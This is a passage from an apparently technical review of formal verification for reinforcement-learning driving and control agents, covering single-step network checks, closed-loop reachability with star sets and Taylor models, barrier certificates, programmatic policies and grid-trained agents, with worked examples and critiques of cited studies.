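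The competition's networks range from about 100 parameters to 138 million, though the tools can't necessarily solve every instance in the benchmark set. The ACAS Xu networks have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters each. The time limits for their 186 instances total six hours, an average of just under two minutes each.

The 2021 study's DQN for driving straight, with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, is well within this range. It has 2,400 weights and biases before the output layer, less than a fifth of the ACAS Xu figure. If its hidden units are ReLUs, as is common, current tools given the network file and a suitable property would have a good chance of deciding within minutes whether the property holds. A property such as "at gaps below 10 m the agent never accelerates" could realistically be added today to the proof about the surrounding program.

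It is harder to say how far this extends to the driving policies of 2025 and 2026, which have millions of parameters. The competition's main track includes image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, but the properties checked for such networks normally concern tiny changes to one picture. For example, in a benchmark with two small vision transformers, each pixel value may change by only 1/255 of its range. A useful driving property covers whole ranges of speeds and distances, and far more units can change state across those ranges. Ladner and colleagues also list a new adaptive-cruise-control benchmark with one network and 50 properties, so driving tasks are starting to enter the comparison.

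Users write properties for these tools in the VNN-LIB format. Its second version, released in 2026, allows nonlinear arithmetic, such as the v² term in a stopping distance. It can also describe properties that involve two runs of the same network, such as "if the agent brakes at some gap, it also brakes at every smaller gap". The two-unit agent violates this requirement, since it brakes at 10 m but not at 2 m.

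### A parking agent and a highway agent

Bellotti, Berta and colleagues, in *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, used Marabou on an agent that parks a simulated Audi e-tron in CARLA. The agent parked successfully in about 96% of attempts. It makes a decision five times a second, using 61 lidar distances and some signals from the vehicle. It also receives the previous four frames, so the lidar alone supplies 305 inputs. Unlike a DQN, the agent outputs continuous values for throttle, brake, steering and reverse, but the verification still checks whether the network can produce a forbidden output at one moment.

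Bellotti and colleagues tested the agent in three situations with a risk of collision, each taken from a successful simulation run. In one, there was a vehicle on either side of the parking space. For each situation they defined two sets of dangerous outputs, such as a throttle of at least 0.9 combined with a steering value of −0.75 or lower, almost no braking and forward gear. Using Marabou, they found that the agent produced no output in any of the six sets.

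This result is weaker than it sounds because the inputs appear to have been only the three recorded observations. For a single fixed input, running the network once gives the same information as a formal proof. Bellotti and colleagues leave verification over input ranges to future work. Verifying a region around each observation would have made better use of Marabou, but would have been much harder with more than 300 inputs.

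They then added random noise to the lidar readings and repeated each test 1,000 times per noise level. Moderate noise sometimes led to dangerous outputs, in 11% of cases in one Gaussian-noise test. In most tests, violations became rarer again at higher noise levels because the agent stayed still more often. Bellotti and colleagues suggest that the car could then ask the driver to take over. Standing still is a reasonable fallback in a car park but would be dangerous on a motorway. These runs are a useful test of robustness, but they can't show that any amount of noise is safe because they only sample it.

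The verification of Prebet and colleagues' highway agent comes closer to fully checking a DQN-style decision at each step. The agent's network scores braking, holding speed and accelerating, and the car takes the action with the highest score. Teuber and colleagues' verifier, NCubeV, checked whether the chosen action always leaves the car able to stop in time, and found 14,917 regions of counterexamples for the first network. With that network, the car crashed in 996 of 1,000 test runs in which the car in front made an emergency stop, although every run began in a state where timely braking would have prevented a crash.

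Prebet and colleagues trace the failure to the training environment, where cars ahead rarely braked hard. In training the second network, they gave a car a 15% chance of starting an emergency stop in each control step. They also began 80% of training runs in states where a crash was still avoidable. Because the computation needed for verification can grow exponentially with the size of the network, they reduced the second network to two layers of 16 units.

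The new agent drove 1,000 test runs with emergency braking without crashing. NCubeV still found 11,059 regions of counterexamples, many of which led to crashes in simulation. This is probably the clearest example in the driving literature of what attempting a proof can add to testing. After 1,000 runs without a crash, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence, and the runs cover only the starting states that the test procedure tends to produce.

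The search took 1.9 hours for just 32 hidden units, whereas the competition allows about two minutes for an ACAS Xu network with many times more parameters. The tasks differ, since NCubeV had to handle curved boundaries and list every region of failure instead of stopping at the first. But the comparison shows that network size alone is a poor guide to verification time.

### How much of a region is unsafe

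The violation rate is the share of the region's volume in which the agent takes the forbidden action. It distinguishes an agent that fails at one point from one that fails across half the region, which a single counterexample cannot do. For the two-unit agent with d from 0 to 0.2 and v from 0.5 to 1, the margin is negative wherever d is below 0.05, so the violation rate is 25%.

Preimage enumeration describes the regions where the unsafe inputs lie. In the example, this is the rectangle with d below 0.05. For a larger network, it is typically a long list of boxes or polytopes (regions with flat sides). Engineers can use the list to see what the failures have in common, collect more training data from those regions, or make a safety wrapper take over there.

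Exact answers take a lot of computation because the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logic puzzle, whereas ordinary verification only has to find one. Approximate methods are much faster, as these results from Marzari and colleagues show. VCAS is a system for aircraft that avoid collisions by climbing or descending, and coverage is the share of the unsafe set that a method identified.

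| Method | Coverage, VCAS | Time, VCAS | Coverage, Dubin's rejoin | Time, Dubin's rejoin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact | 100% | 6,352 s | not reported | not reported |
| PREMAP | 90.8% | 12.8 s | 78.7% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.65 s | 85.0% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 90.5% | 0.3 s | 90.1% | 66 s |

The two ProVe methods rely partly on sampling, so their guarantees are probabilistic, with errors of at most 0.5% in these experiments. For diagnosing an agent, 90% coverage in under a second is a good trade-off when the exact answer takes an hour and three quarters.

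However, a safety wrapper that takes over only in the listed regions would leave the agent in control in the missing 10% of the unsafe set. The wrapper needs an outer approximation, which contains every unsafe input and some safe ones. The INVPROP method calculates such approximations, but Marzari and colleagues report that it scales poorly to large policies.

The violation rate measures the share of the input space that leads to violations, not how often the car would crash. It weights all inputs equally, but a car spends most of its time in a small part of that space. An agent with a violation rate of 0.1% could therefore fail often if those inputs described ordinary rush-hour traffic, while an agent with a rate of 25% might never fail if it never got that close to an obstacle at speed.

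### The region, the next step and the tipping point

A proof covers only the region and the forbidden action that someone has specified. If an engineer had checked the two-unit agent only from 10 m upward, the check would have missed the failure at 2 m. The parking study has a similar gap in the outputs it checks. Its two checks on reversing cover throttle values from 0.05 to 0.5 and values of at least 0.75, so an agent that reversed toward the vehicle behind it with a throttle of 0.6 would pass both.

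A region can also be too broad and include inputs that no real scene could produce. For example, a box over five successive lidar frames includes sequences in which a wall is 3 m away in one frame, 20 m away in the next and 3 m away again in the one after. A counterexample made of such frames correctly describes the network's behaviour but is irrelevant to driving. Extra constraints can exclude the most obvious cases. The problem is worse for agents with an internal memory, because verification would require determining which memory contents can arise from an actual drive. Marzari and colleagues describe this as an open problem.

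Even a well-chosen property covers only one decision at a time. Suppose the two-unit agent is 20 m from the obstacle at 17 m/s, and braking slows the car by 8 m/s every second. The car could stop within about 18 m, and the agent provably starts to brake. But when the gap falls below 5 m, keeping speed gets the higher score, so the agent releases the brakes and hits the obstacle at about 7 m/s. The proof for gaps of 10 to 20 m is still correct, but it doesn't cover the whole approach.

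The switch at 5 m also shows that a small measurement error can change the agent's action. The agent brakes fully at 5.1 m and not at all at 4.9 m, so an error of 20 cm in the measured distance is enough. Better training cannot remove all such switches. A network's scores change continuously with its inputs, so if an agent brakes in one state and accelerates in another, any path between the two states must include a point where two actions tie for the highest score and the preferred action changes. Therefore, only an agent that always takes the same action can meet the requirement that small errors never change the action anywhere in the input space.

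Engineers can instead prove that the tipping points, where the agent switches from one action to another, lie where they do little harm. In the verified region of the example, a car 10 m from the obstacle would have to underestimate the distance by more than 5 m before the agent stopped braking. When two actions are nearly tied, rounding in the computer's arithmetic can determine which one the agent chooses. One wrong choice that lasts a tenth of a second may hardly matter, but an agent that switches back and forth at every step may brake with only half the force it needs.

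## What can be proved about a DDPG controller over time

A DDPG actor outputs a continuous value instead of choosing from a list of actions, so a verifier has no action scores to compare. It can prove bounds on the output, for example that the brake value is at least 0.3 at every gap below 20 m. But whether 0.3 is enough to prevent a crash depends on the car's speed and the actor's later outputs. To determine whether the car can crash, the verifier has to analyse the actor and the vehicle model together over time.

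### Following every run at once

The calculation starts with a set of states, such as all gaps from 97 to 97.5 m combined with all speeds from 25.2 to 25.5 m/s. It then repeats three steps:

1. Calculate a set that contains every action the network can output for these states.
2. Apply the vehicle model to the states and actions to get a set that contains every possible next state.
3. Check this set for unsafe states, and continue with it if there are none.

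If 50 rounds produce no unsafe state, no run from the start set becomes unsafe within 50 steps. If a round produces unsafe states, the verdict is usually "unknown", because the round may produce states that the car cannot reach.

Much of the difficulty lies in combining the states with the actions. Suppose a controller halves the car's speed every second. A car that starts at 10 to 12 m/s is at 5 to 6 m/s one second later. A verifier that stores only ranges calculates a reduction of 5 to 6 m/s and subtracts it from the starting range, which gives a lowest speed of 10 − 6 = 4 m/s and a highest speed of 12 − 5 = 7 m/s. Both results pair a starting speed with an action that the controller would choose only at a different speed.

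| Time | True speeds (m/s) | Speeds calculated from ranges (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 10 to 12 | 10 to 12 |
| 1 s | 5 to 6 | 4 to 7 |
| 2 s | 2.5 to 3 | 0.5 to 5 |
| 3 s | 1.25 to 1.5 | −2 to 4.75 |

After three seconds, the range of speeds the verifier calculates includes reversing. If the controller removes a share k of the speed each second, the true range shrinks by a factor of 1 − k each second, while the calculated range grows by a factor of 1 + k. A controller that corrects differences strongly may drive well, but this method fails sooner on it.

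### How star sets link states to actions

Tran, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Safety Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning Control*, solved this problem with star sets. A star set writes every state x in the form

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + αₘvₘ

where c is a centre, v₁ to vₘ are fixed directions, and the weights α₁ to αₘ have to satisfy a list of linear constraints.

In the example, the starting speed is 11 + α, with α between −1 and 1. The controller reduces it by 5.5 + 0.5α, with the same α. The new speed is therefore also 5.5 + 0.5α, which ranges from exactly 5 to 6 m/s.

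ReLU units require the verifier to split the set of possible speeds. Suppose the controller instead reduces the speed by ReLU(v − 11), which equals ReLU(α). If α is zero or more, the new speed is (11 + α) − α = 11 m/s. If α is negative, the controller does nothing and the speed stays at 11 + α, which is between 10 and 11 m/s. The verifier stores these two cases as two stars, each with its own constraint on α that records which starting speeds lead to that action. Tracking only the ranges of the speed and the reduction would give a new speed of 9 to 12 m/s.

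For ReLU networks and linear vehicle models that advance in fixed steps, this method gives the exact reachable set. A linear calculation changes only a star's centre and directions, and a split only adds a constraint. However, each split can double the number of stars, and the splits accumulate from step to step.

Tran and colleagues therefore also used an approximate version, which encloses all the stars in a single box after each step. The box loses the connection between gap and speed, but the next step starts with new weights and again links each state to its action.

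### The emergency-braking study

Tran and colleagues applied both versions to a DDPG agent they had trained in CARLA to stop for a stationary vehicle. In training, the car drove at 90 to 100 km/h until it detected the obstacle about 100 m ahead, and the agent then took control of the brake. The actor had hidden layers of 50 and 30 units. It received the speed and the distance to the obstacle and, fifteen times a second, output a brake value between 0 and 1. The reward penalised collisions according to the force of the impact and penalised stopping more than 5 m from the obstacle. In one run after training, the agent took over 97.3 m from the obstacle at 25.55 m/s, and the car stopped 1.88 m from it after 8.53 s.

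For the proof, a linear vehicle model took the place of CARLA:

gap ← gap − v/15
v ← v + u/15

Here u is the acceleration, which is negative during braking. Another network, with 80 neurons, converted the brake value and the speed into u. Tran and colleagues ran the model and CARLA from the same starting state and reported a close match.

The speed enters this calculation three times, as an input to the actor, to the conversion network and to the vehicle model. A method that stores only ranges cannot ensure that all three use the same speed. Both an interval method and an older method based on polyhedra produced sets too large to be useful after only two steps, or 0.13 s, when started from gaps of 97 to 97.5 m and speeds of 25.2 to 25.5 m/s.

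Tran and colleagues compared approximate and exact versions of the star-set method over 50 steps. The approximate version's error relative to the exact one was almost zero for the first 45 steps and very small for the last five. The approximate version took 104 s, while the exact version took 831 s because the number of stars grew over time.

The property they verified is stricter than "no collision". It requires the time to collision, assuming the car keeps its current acceleration, to be longer than the time the car would need to stop under full braking. Tran and colleagues estimated that stopping time as v/12.5 seconds, which gives a stopping distance of v²/25. For a car that is currently braking at b m/s², the property works out as

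gap > (v²/12.5) · (1 − b/25)

Under full braking, b is 12.5 and the required gap is v²/25, which is the stopping distance. With no braking, the required gap is twice as large. A car coasting at 20 m/s therefore violates the property at any gap of 32 m or less, even though full braking would stop it within 16 m. As long as the property holds, full braking can still prevent a collision, provided the car can actually decelerate at 12.5 m/s².

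### What the verified speeds mean

Tran and colleagues proved the property for 60 steps from the start set above. They then divided the starting gaps into ranges of 10 m and, for each range, raised the top speed until the tool could no longer prove the property for 50 steps. The last two columns of this table are calculated with the study's formulas, using the smallest gap in each range. They show the highest speed at which a car would pass the same 50-step test without ever braking, and the highest speed from which full braking would stop it in time.

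| Starting gap (m) | Verified up to (m/s) | Passes without braking up to (m/s) | Full braking is enough up to (m/s) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10–20 | 4 | 2.8 | 15.8 |
| 20–30 | 7 | 5.3 | 22.4 |
| 30–40 | 8 | 7.6 | 27.4 |
| 40–50 | 10 | 9.7 | 31.6 |
| 50–60 | 15 | 11.7 | 35.4 |
| 60–70 | 19 | 13.6 | 38.7 |
| 70–80 | 21 | 15.3 | 41.8 |
| 80–90 | 24 | 17.0 | 44.7 |
| 90–100 | 26 | 18.7 | 47.4 |

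At 40 to 50 m, the controller is verified only up to 10 m/s, although full braking would be enough at three times that speed. A car that never braked would pass this test at up to 9.7 m/s, because the 50 steps last only 3.33 s and the car would still be far enough away at the end. The result for this range is therefore almost no evidence that the agent brakes.

The result for 90 to 100 m is much more informative. A car that never brakes would satisfy the stricter property only at speeds up to 18.7 m/s, so the agent must slow down in time from higher speeds. The stricter property matters here because even an agent that never brakes would satisfy "no collision within 50 steps". At 26 m/s, it would cover 87 m in that time and not reach an obstacle 90 m away.

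At shorter distances, the tool proves safety only at low speeds. Its verdict above those speeds is "uncertain", which does not show that the agent would crash. It could mean that the agent brakes too late or that the calculated sets are too large. Training also did little to prepare the agent for a car that starts 45 m from an obstacle at 15 m/s, since the training runs began about 100 m away at 25 m/s or more.

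The time limit is the more serious gap. Even the 60-step proof covers only 4 s, whereas the car in the sample run needed 8.53 s to stop. Full braking from 25 m/s takes 2 s, and Tran and colleagues chose enough steps to cover twice that time. But their agent brakes much more gently. At 4 s, the proof guarantees only that full braking could still stop the car, and the agent might not brake fully. A safety wrapper that took over at that point and braked fully would complete the proof within the model.

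The approximate version takes about 2.1 s of computing time per step, so at the same rate, verifying the whole stop (128 steps in the sample run) might take about four and a half minutes. The main uncertainty is whether the sets would stay small enough.

### Cruise control and the verdict "uncertain"

Tran and colleagues also tested four networks for adaptive cruise control. These had been trained to replace a model predictive controller and were not DDPG agents. A model predictive controller plans ahead by solving an optimisation problem at each step. In the test, the ego vehicle is driving at about 30 m/s when a slightly faster car 79 to 100 m ahead begins to slow down. For five seconds, the gap must stay above 10 m plus the distance the ego vehicle covers in 1.4 s, which makes 52 m at 30 m/s. The vehicle model is nonlinear and has six variables.

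They checked each network on ten ranges of starting positions for the car ahead:

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Proved safe | Uncertain | Time per range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 × 20 | 9 | 1 | 210 to 265 s |
| 5 × 20 | 10 | 0 | 289 to 360 s |
| 7 × 20 | 7 | 3 | 393 to 598 s |
| 10 × 20 | 5 | 5 | 1,762 to 3,852 s |

The verification result for the largest network is uncertain in half of the ranges, but that is weak evidence that it drives worse. In random simulations, Tran and colleagues found no violation by any of the four networks in these ranges. They found violations only when the car ahead started at least 20 m closer, and then violations occurred with all four networks. The results were probably uncertain because the reachable sets grew too large over the five seconds to prove safety.

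Later tools have made this type of problem much easier. *POLAR-Express* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) uses Taylor models, each made up of a polynomial and a small error range. In the halved-speed example, the polynomial would be 0.5v₀ after one second and 0.25v₀ after two, where v₀ is the starting speed. Every later state therefore stays linked to the starting state over many steps, instead of only to the action within one step.

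A comparison of seven tools used a cruise-control benchmark over 50 time steps, with a network of three hidden layers of 20 units. POLAR-Express proved the property in under 3 s, CORA in 4 s, RINO in 10 s and Verisig 2.0 in 33 minutes. NNV, the toolbox that contains the star-set method, returned "unknown", as did JuliaReach. α,β-CROWN, combined with a tool for the vehicle's motion, also returned "unknown", after 30 minutes. α,β-CROWN may be the strongest tool for single decisions, but tight bounds on a network's output are not enough if the rest of the calculation ignores how that output depends on the state.

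The developers of POLAR-Express ran this comparison themselves, although they tuned each tool's settings. They also found that on a 12-variable quadrotor benchmark, simulated runs left the reachable sets CORA calculated. Those sets were therefore not over-approximations, so a "safe" verdict based on them could be false.

### Good simulated runs without a proof

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Verification in the Loop*, tried to verify two DDPG controllers that had done well in simulation. One had to slow a vehicle that was closing in on another and then settle at a set distance behind it. The other had to steer a Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear test system, past an unsafe region to a goal. They simulated 500 runs of each:

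| Task | Safe runs | Runs that reached the goal | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cruise control | 99.8% | 99.8% | unknown |
| Oscillator | 100% | 79.2% | unknown |

For the cruise controller, the calculated set grew extremely fast after about ten steps, or one second. But one of the 500 simulated runs broke the safety requirement (99.8% were safe), so even a better verifier could not have returned "safe". For the oscillator, all 500 runs were safe, so the proof may have failed only because the method was too coarse. The verdict does not establish whether every other run would be safe.

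Wang and colleagues proposed using the verifier during training instead of on a finished controller. Their method changes the controller's parameters slightly in both directions, calculates the reachable set for each version, and moves toward the version whose set is further from the unsafe region and closer to the goal. For cruise control, this produced a verified controller after about 60 updates, while DDPG needed about 13,600 training iterations and ended without a proof.

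This comparison is not like for like. The proved cruise controller was a linear formula with only two parameters:

u = 0.659 · gap − 2.377 · speed

DDPG had failed to learn a linear controller, so Wang and colleagues gave it a small network with ten hidden units. Their method also failed when they tried to train a network for cruise control over 75 steps, because the task requires a controller that reacts strongly to small differences. They then limited the network to avoiding the unsafe region and used a linear controller to reach the goal. On the oscillator, their method produced a verified network, but it had only two hidden units.

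The cruise-control task can also require harder braking than ordinary driving. If its units are metres and seconds, the vehicle in the worst starting state is closing at 12 m/s with 2 m left before the unsafe region. Avoiding that region would take a deceleration of 36 m/s², several times what a road car can achieve.

### Branching with a DQN in the loop

Closed-loop verification is harder for a DQN agent because its actions jump between discrete values. If the agent brakes in some states of a set and holds speed in others, the verifier has to follow both cases, and each resulting set may split again at the next step. With five possible actions and ten steps, there are up to 5¹⁰, or about 9.8 million, action sequences. Enclosing all outcomes in one set avoids the branching but adds every state in between, including many that the car cannot reach.

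Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, limited the branching with a grid. Their example was the mountain car, a standard exercise in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. The network had five hidden layers of 30 units and gave each of three actions a score. They fitted it to precomputed Q-values instead of training it as a DQN, but it picks actions as a DQN does.

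They divided the positions and speeds into 341,523 cells and used a verifier to find every action the network could choose within each cell. Their algorithm then followed all these actions and marked every cell the car could reach. When different action sequences lead to the same cell, the algorithm merges them, so it never follows more than 341,523 cells at a time, however many steps it covers.

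The verifier found 344,127 possible actions, so at most 2,604 cells, less than 1%, allowed more than one action. This is far less branching than the theoretical maximum for this network. Finding the actions took 73 s with the tool ReluVal and almost 16 hours with Reluplex. Over time, the set of reachable cells shrank to the goal at the top of the hill, which proved that the car gets there from every starting state. The proof still succeeded when disturbances could change the control by up to a quarter of the engine's full force.

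Cells had to be small where the car moves slowly. If a cell overlaps its own set of next states, the algorithm has to allow for the car staying there forever, so Julian and Kochenderfer kept splitting such cells. Splitting is practical with two inputs, but the number of cells grows quickly with each additional input.

Taylor models can also handle discrete actions in some cases. POLAR-Express took 13 s to verify 30 steps of a quadrotor whose network chooses from a finite list of actions. The starting positions varied by only 0.025 in two directions, which probably limited the branching.

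### How large a system the tools can handle

In 2019, the most scalable method in Tran and colleagues' overview could verify 50 steps with a 500-neuron network in 18 minutes. The hardest benchmark in the 2023 comparison had 12 state variables and a network with three layers of 64 units. Only POLAR-Express solved it, in about nine minutes. Verisig 2.0 ran for almost five hours and failed during the first step.

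These networks have hundreds of units, whereas the driving policy of Jaeger and colleagues has two million parameters. Traffic is as much of an obstacle as network size. Even if each car moves along a single lane, the model needs at least a position and a speed for each one, so 20 cars need at least 40 variables. The model also has to include everything the other drivers might do, which enlarges the reachable set at every step.

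In 2026, Marzari and colleagues still described scalability as the main bottleneck for proofs over several steps. They also noted that this kind of verification lacks standardised benchmarks, which makes progress hard to measure. A complete proof is realistic for a small braking or cruise-control network in a simple scenario, but these results give no evidence that the same methods could cover a policy with millions of parameters in dense traffic.

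### Proofs without a time limit

A proof that covers a fixed number of control steps can be enough for an emergency stop if the car is stationary by the last step. A cruise controller may run for hours, so such a proof may cover only part of its operation.

No algorithm can decide safety over unlimited time for every system of this kind. Reachability is already undecidable for hybrid automata in general, and *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) proves that a neural network in the loop makes it undecidable even for trivial vehicle models. The result holds even for networks of fixed depth with three inputs and three outputs. When the network's output becomes the next state, the loop can store information and imitate a two-counter machine, which can run any computer program.

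Individual systems can still be proved safe for all time. Suppose that after five seconds every state the car can reach lies within the original start set. The car can then reach no new states in the next five seconds, so if the first five seconds are safe, it is safe forever. The proof requires the calculated set of reachable states to fit inside the start set, so even a small over-approximation in each step can prevent it.

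A certificate avoids following the runs altogether. It is a function V that assigns a number to each state. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, used three conditions, with fixed numbers α > β and ε > 0:

- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- From any state outside the goal where V is at most β, one step of the controller lowers V by at least ε.

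If a run satisfies these conditions, V starts at or below β and keeps falling until the run reaches the goal. V therefore never rises to α, so the run cannot become unsafe on the way. If V has a lower bound, it cannot keep falling forever, so the run must reach the goal. This type of certificate proves both safety and arrival at the goal, whereas a barrier certificate proves only safety and a Lyapunov function proves only arrival.

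The invariant from the proofs in differential dynamic logic, gap > v²/2b, can be written as a barrier certificate:

V = v²/2b − gap

V is negative exactly when the invariant holds, so it is enough to prove that no single step takes V from a negative value to zero or above. The proof requires one copy of the controller, whereas an ordinary network verifier would require 50 connected copies to follow 50 steps.

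For more complicated systems, nobody may know a suitable formula for V, so Mandal and colleagues trained a second network to serve as V, together with the controller. They used the verifier Marabou to search for states that broke a condition, added points near each counterexample to the training data, and repeated the process until Marabou found no more counterexamples. The proof comes from Marabou's check of every condition rather than from the training, so it is valid however V was found.

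Mandal and colleagues' test case was a spacecraft that had to dock with another while obeying a speed limit that fell as the two got closer. The controller had two hidden layers of 20 units, and the certificate had two of 30. With a limit of 12 hours per attempt, standard certificates succeeded only once, for starting positions within 1 m of the target in each direction. They then used ordinary code to fix the certificate's value, V, in goal and unsafe states, which left the certificate network less to learn and extended the range to 3 m.

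To go further, they trained a series of controllers, each with its own certificate. Each new controller only had to bring the spacecraft into the area where an earlier one was already proved to work. Five of them covered starting positions up to 11 m away, after just over 5.7 hours of computation.

The guarantee of docking has no useful deadline. Mandal and colleagues set β to 1 and ε to 0.0000001. If V can fall as low as −10, the proof allows up to 110 million steps before docking, although most of the controllers they simulated needed between 50 and 60 on average. A larger ε would shorten the deadline but be harder to satisfy.

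This method also changes the controller during the search, so its proof applies to the final version, not the one reinforcement learning originally produced. An engineer who wants to verify an existing DDPG braking controller could keep it fixed and train only the certificate. If the search then failed, the engineer would not know whether the controller was unsafe or the certificate was hard to find.

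Absolute safety may be impossible for a system that behaves randomly, but a proof can bound its probability of failure. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calculates sound upper bounds on the probability that a policy with random actions reaches an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. This method suits agents trained with PPO, for example, if their actions remain random after training.

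Certificates can extend such bounds to unlimited time. Suppose a function V of the state is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and never rises on average from one step to the next. Such a function is called a supermartingale. If V is 0.001 at the start, the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 0.1%. According to *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (2026), such certificates can provide lower bounds on the probability of safety even in continuous state spaces. In traffic, the average change in V depends on how likely other drivers are to brake or change lane, so a bound of 0.1% holds only if the model has those probabilities right.

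## Replacing the network with something finite

Closed-loop tools work poorly on networks of more than a few hundred units, so several groups have changed the agent instead of the tool. They write the policy as a short program, train the network on a finite grid of states, or build a finite model of what the network does. Ordinary logical tools can then check the result.

### A racing driver in a few lines of code

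Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DDPG agent in the racing simulator TORCS and then searched for a short program that drives like it. The agent received 29 sensor readings and controlled steering and acceleration. The programs could contain only if-then-else conditions and PID controllers, which are standard formulas that add terms for the current error, its recent sum and its latest change.

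On the Aalborg track, the search produced this steering program, where x is the car's position relative to the centre of the track and t is the current step:

steer = −0.97·x_t − 0.05·(x_t + … + x_{t−4}) − 49.98·(x_t − x_{t−1})

The car steers back toward the centre, and does so harder if it is moving away from it.

The search begins with programs that imitate the network on a recorded lap. In each round, the current program drives a lap, and the network supplies the action it would have taken in each situation. The search then looks for a similar program whose actions are closer to the network's, and it stops when the reward no longer improves. The program drives these laps because straying slightly from the network's path leads to situations missing from the recorded lap. Without these laps, twelve hours of searching produced no program that could finish the race. When the search had no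 network to imitate, it found a program for the easier track only, and that program took twice as long per lap.

A solver can prove inequalities about such a program for all inputs, since the program consists of a few multiplications and additions. Verma and colleagues report this one for steering:

|x_t − x_{t−1}| + … + |x_{t−4} − x_{t−5}| < 0.006 → |steer_t − steer_{t−1}| < 0.11

If the car's position has barely changed over the last six readings, the steering changes by less than 0.11 in one step. They report a similar bound of 0.49 for acceleration, based on readings of engine speed.

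Anyone can check these bounds with a calculator. The acceleration program aims for an engine speed of 0.44 when the car is almost exactly in the centre and 0.40 otherwise. Switching between the targets changes its output by about 0.16, and a change of 0.006 in engine speed adds at most 0.32, for a total of 0.48, which is within the reported bound. The steering bound of 0.11 does not hold for the program above. If the car drives steadily and then shifts by just under 0.006 in a single step, the last term alone changes by almost 49.98 · 0.006 ≈ 0.30. The steering program for the other track has nearly the same weakness, so the bound must belong to a different program or depend on a condition that the paper does not state. The error is easy to find because the program is so short, whereas a wrong claim about a DDPG network would be much harder to spot.

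Verma and colleagues wrote that existing verifiers could not handle their DDPG network in a reasonable time. The network had three layers of 600 units, while Reluplex had been tested on layers of at most 300. This comparison is probably out of date, since current tools accept much larger networks and properties that compare two outputs of the same network.

Neither inequality shows that the car stays on the track, which would require a vehicle model. The program is also slower than the network:

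| Track | Lap time, DDPG network | Lap time, program | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CG-Speedway-1 | 54.27 s | 61.56 s | 13% |
| Aalborg | 109.66 s | 158.87 s | 45% |

On four tracks that neither had driven before, the network crashed every time, after 1.6 to 3.2 km, while the program finished all four races. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) suggests that the programs may have coped better with sharp bends because they drove more slowly, not because they were programs. It tests this by training DDPG agents with a reward that makes the car slow down. The lap times make the explanation plausible. This weakens the claim that programs drive better, but doesn't affect the argument for using them because they are suited to formal proof.

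### Agents that see only grid cells

*Learning on Abstract Domains* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) keeps the network but puts a grid between the measurements and its inputs. If a car is at position 0.19 with speed 0.01, the network receives only the bounds of the surrounding cell, such as 0 to 0.2 for position and 0 to 0.02 for speed. It therefore chooses the same action everywhere in the cell. The method works with DQN, DDPG and PPO, and requires only that the network take twice as many inputs.

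This removes the hardest part of a grid proof, which is finding every action a network might output within a cell. The verifier runs the network once per cell, calculates a box that contains every state the action can lead to, and adds a transition to each cell the box overlaps.

One task was the mountain car, which Julian and Kochenderfer had also used. The agent was a DQN with two layers of 32 units, and the cells were 0.00001 wide in position and 0.000001 in speed. The full grid would have about 25 billion cells, but the search reached only 1.3 million of them. It took about 20 minutes to prove that the car always gets to the top. The proof covers only starting positions from −0.5001 to −0.5, on a track that runs from −1.2 to 0.6.

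The task closest to driving was a platoon of four cars following each other closely, with seven state variables and a DDPG agent. The search reached its limit of 10 million cells after six hours without finding a collision. This rules out collisions in every run up to some length, but does not prove that the cars never collide, because longer runs might reach cells the search had not visited.

Choosing the cell size is a compromise. In the mountain car and cartpole tasks, coarser cells lowered the agent's reward, while finer cells gave the model checker more work. Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, automated the choice:

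1. Train the agent on a coarse grid.
2. Run the model checker on the trained agent.
3. If a property fails, split the cells where it fails and continue training on the finer grid.
4. Repeat until the model checker has proved every property.

Suppose the mountain car appears to fail to reach the hilltop from the cell with positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. The property involves only the position, so the tool splits the cell at position 0.1 and leaves the speed range alone. It does not check whether the failure is real or a false alarm. An unnecessary split takes extra time but does not make the proof unsound.

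Jin, Tian and colleagues tested the method on 16 combinations of network and property across six control tasks, and proved all 16. For networks trained in the ordinary way, the tool Verisig 2.0 proved only eight. This comparison is less one-sided than it sounds, because Verisig could not express six of the remaining eight properties. It returned "unknown" for the other two, which no sound verifier could have proved, since simulations found violations of both. The agents trained on grids earned about the same rewards as those trained in the ordinary way.

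The size of the network hardly affects the checking time. When the mountain car's network grew from 16 to 200 units per layer, the average time per round of checking rose from 27 to 29 s, while Verisig's time on the ordinary networks rose from 46 s to just over an hour.

The number of state variables matters far more, and none of the six tasks has more than four. The tasks include balancing a pole and steadying a cart on a spring, but no road driving. Twenty cars described by 40 variables would give 10⁴⁰ cells, even with only ten cells per variable. The model checker visits only the cells the cars can reach, but in unpredictable traffic they can still reach a great many.

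Training on a grid also loses some of DDPG's appeal. Its actor can normally adjust steering smoothly, but on a grid the output is constant within each cell and may jump from one cell to the next.

The proof also depends on the box of next states being large enough. In an example in the *Trainify* paper, the positions range from 0 to 0.2, the speeds from 0 to 0.02, and the new speed is

v + 0.001 − 0.0025 · cos(3p)

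where p is the position. The paper gives the new speeds as −0.0035 to 0.0165. But a car at position 0.2 with speed 0.02 reaches 0.0189, which is outside this range. A model checker that relied on the printed range would miss real movements and could return a false "safe". This may be only a slip in the text. The tool itself calculates the range with a numerical optimiser, though, and such optimisers do not generally guarantee that they have found the true extremes.

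### A table extracted from a trained network

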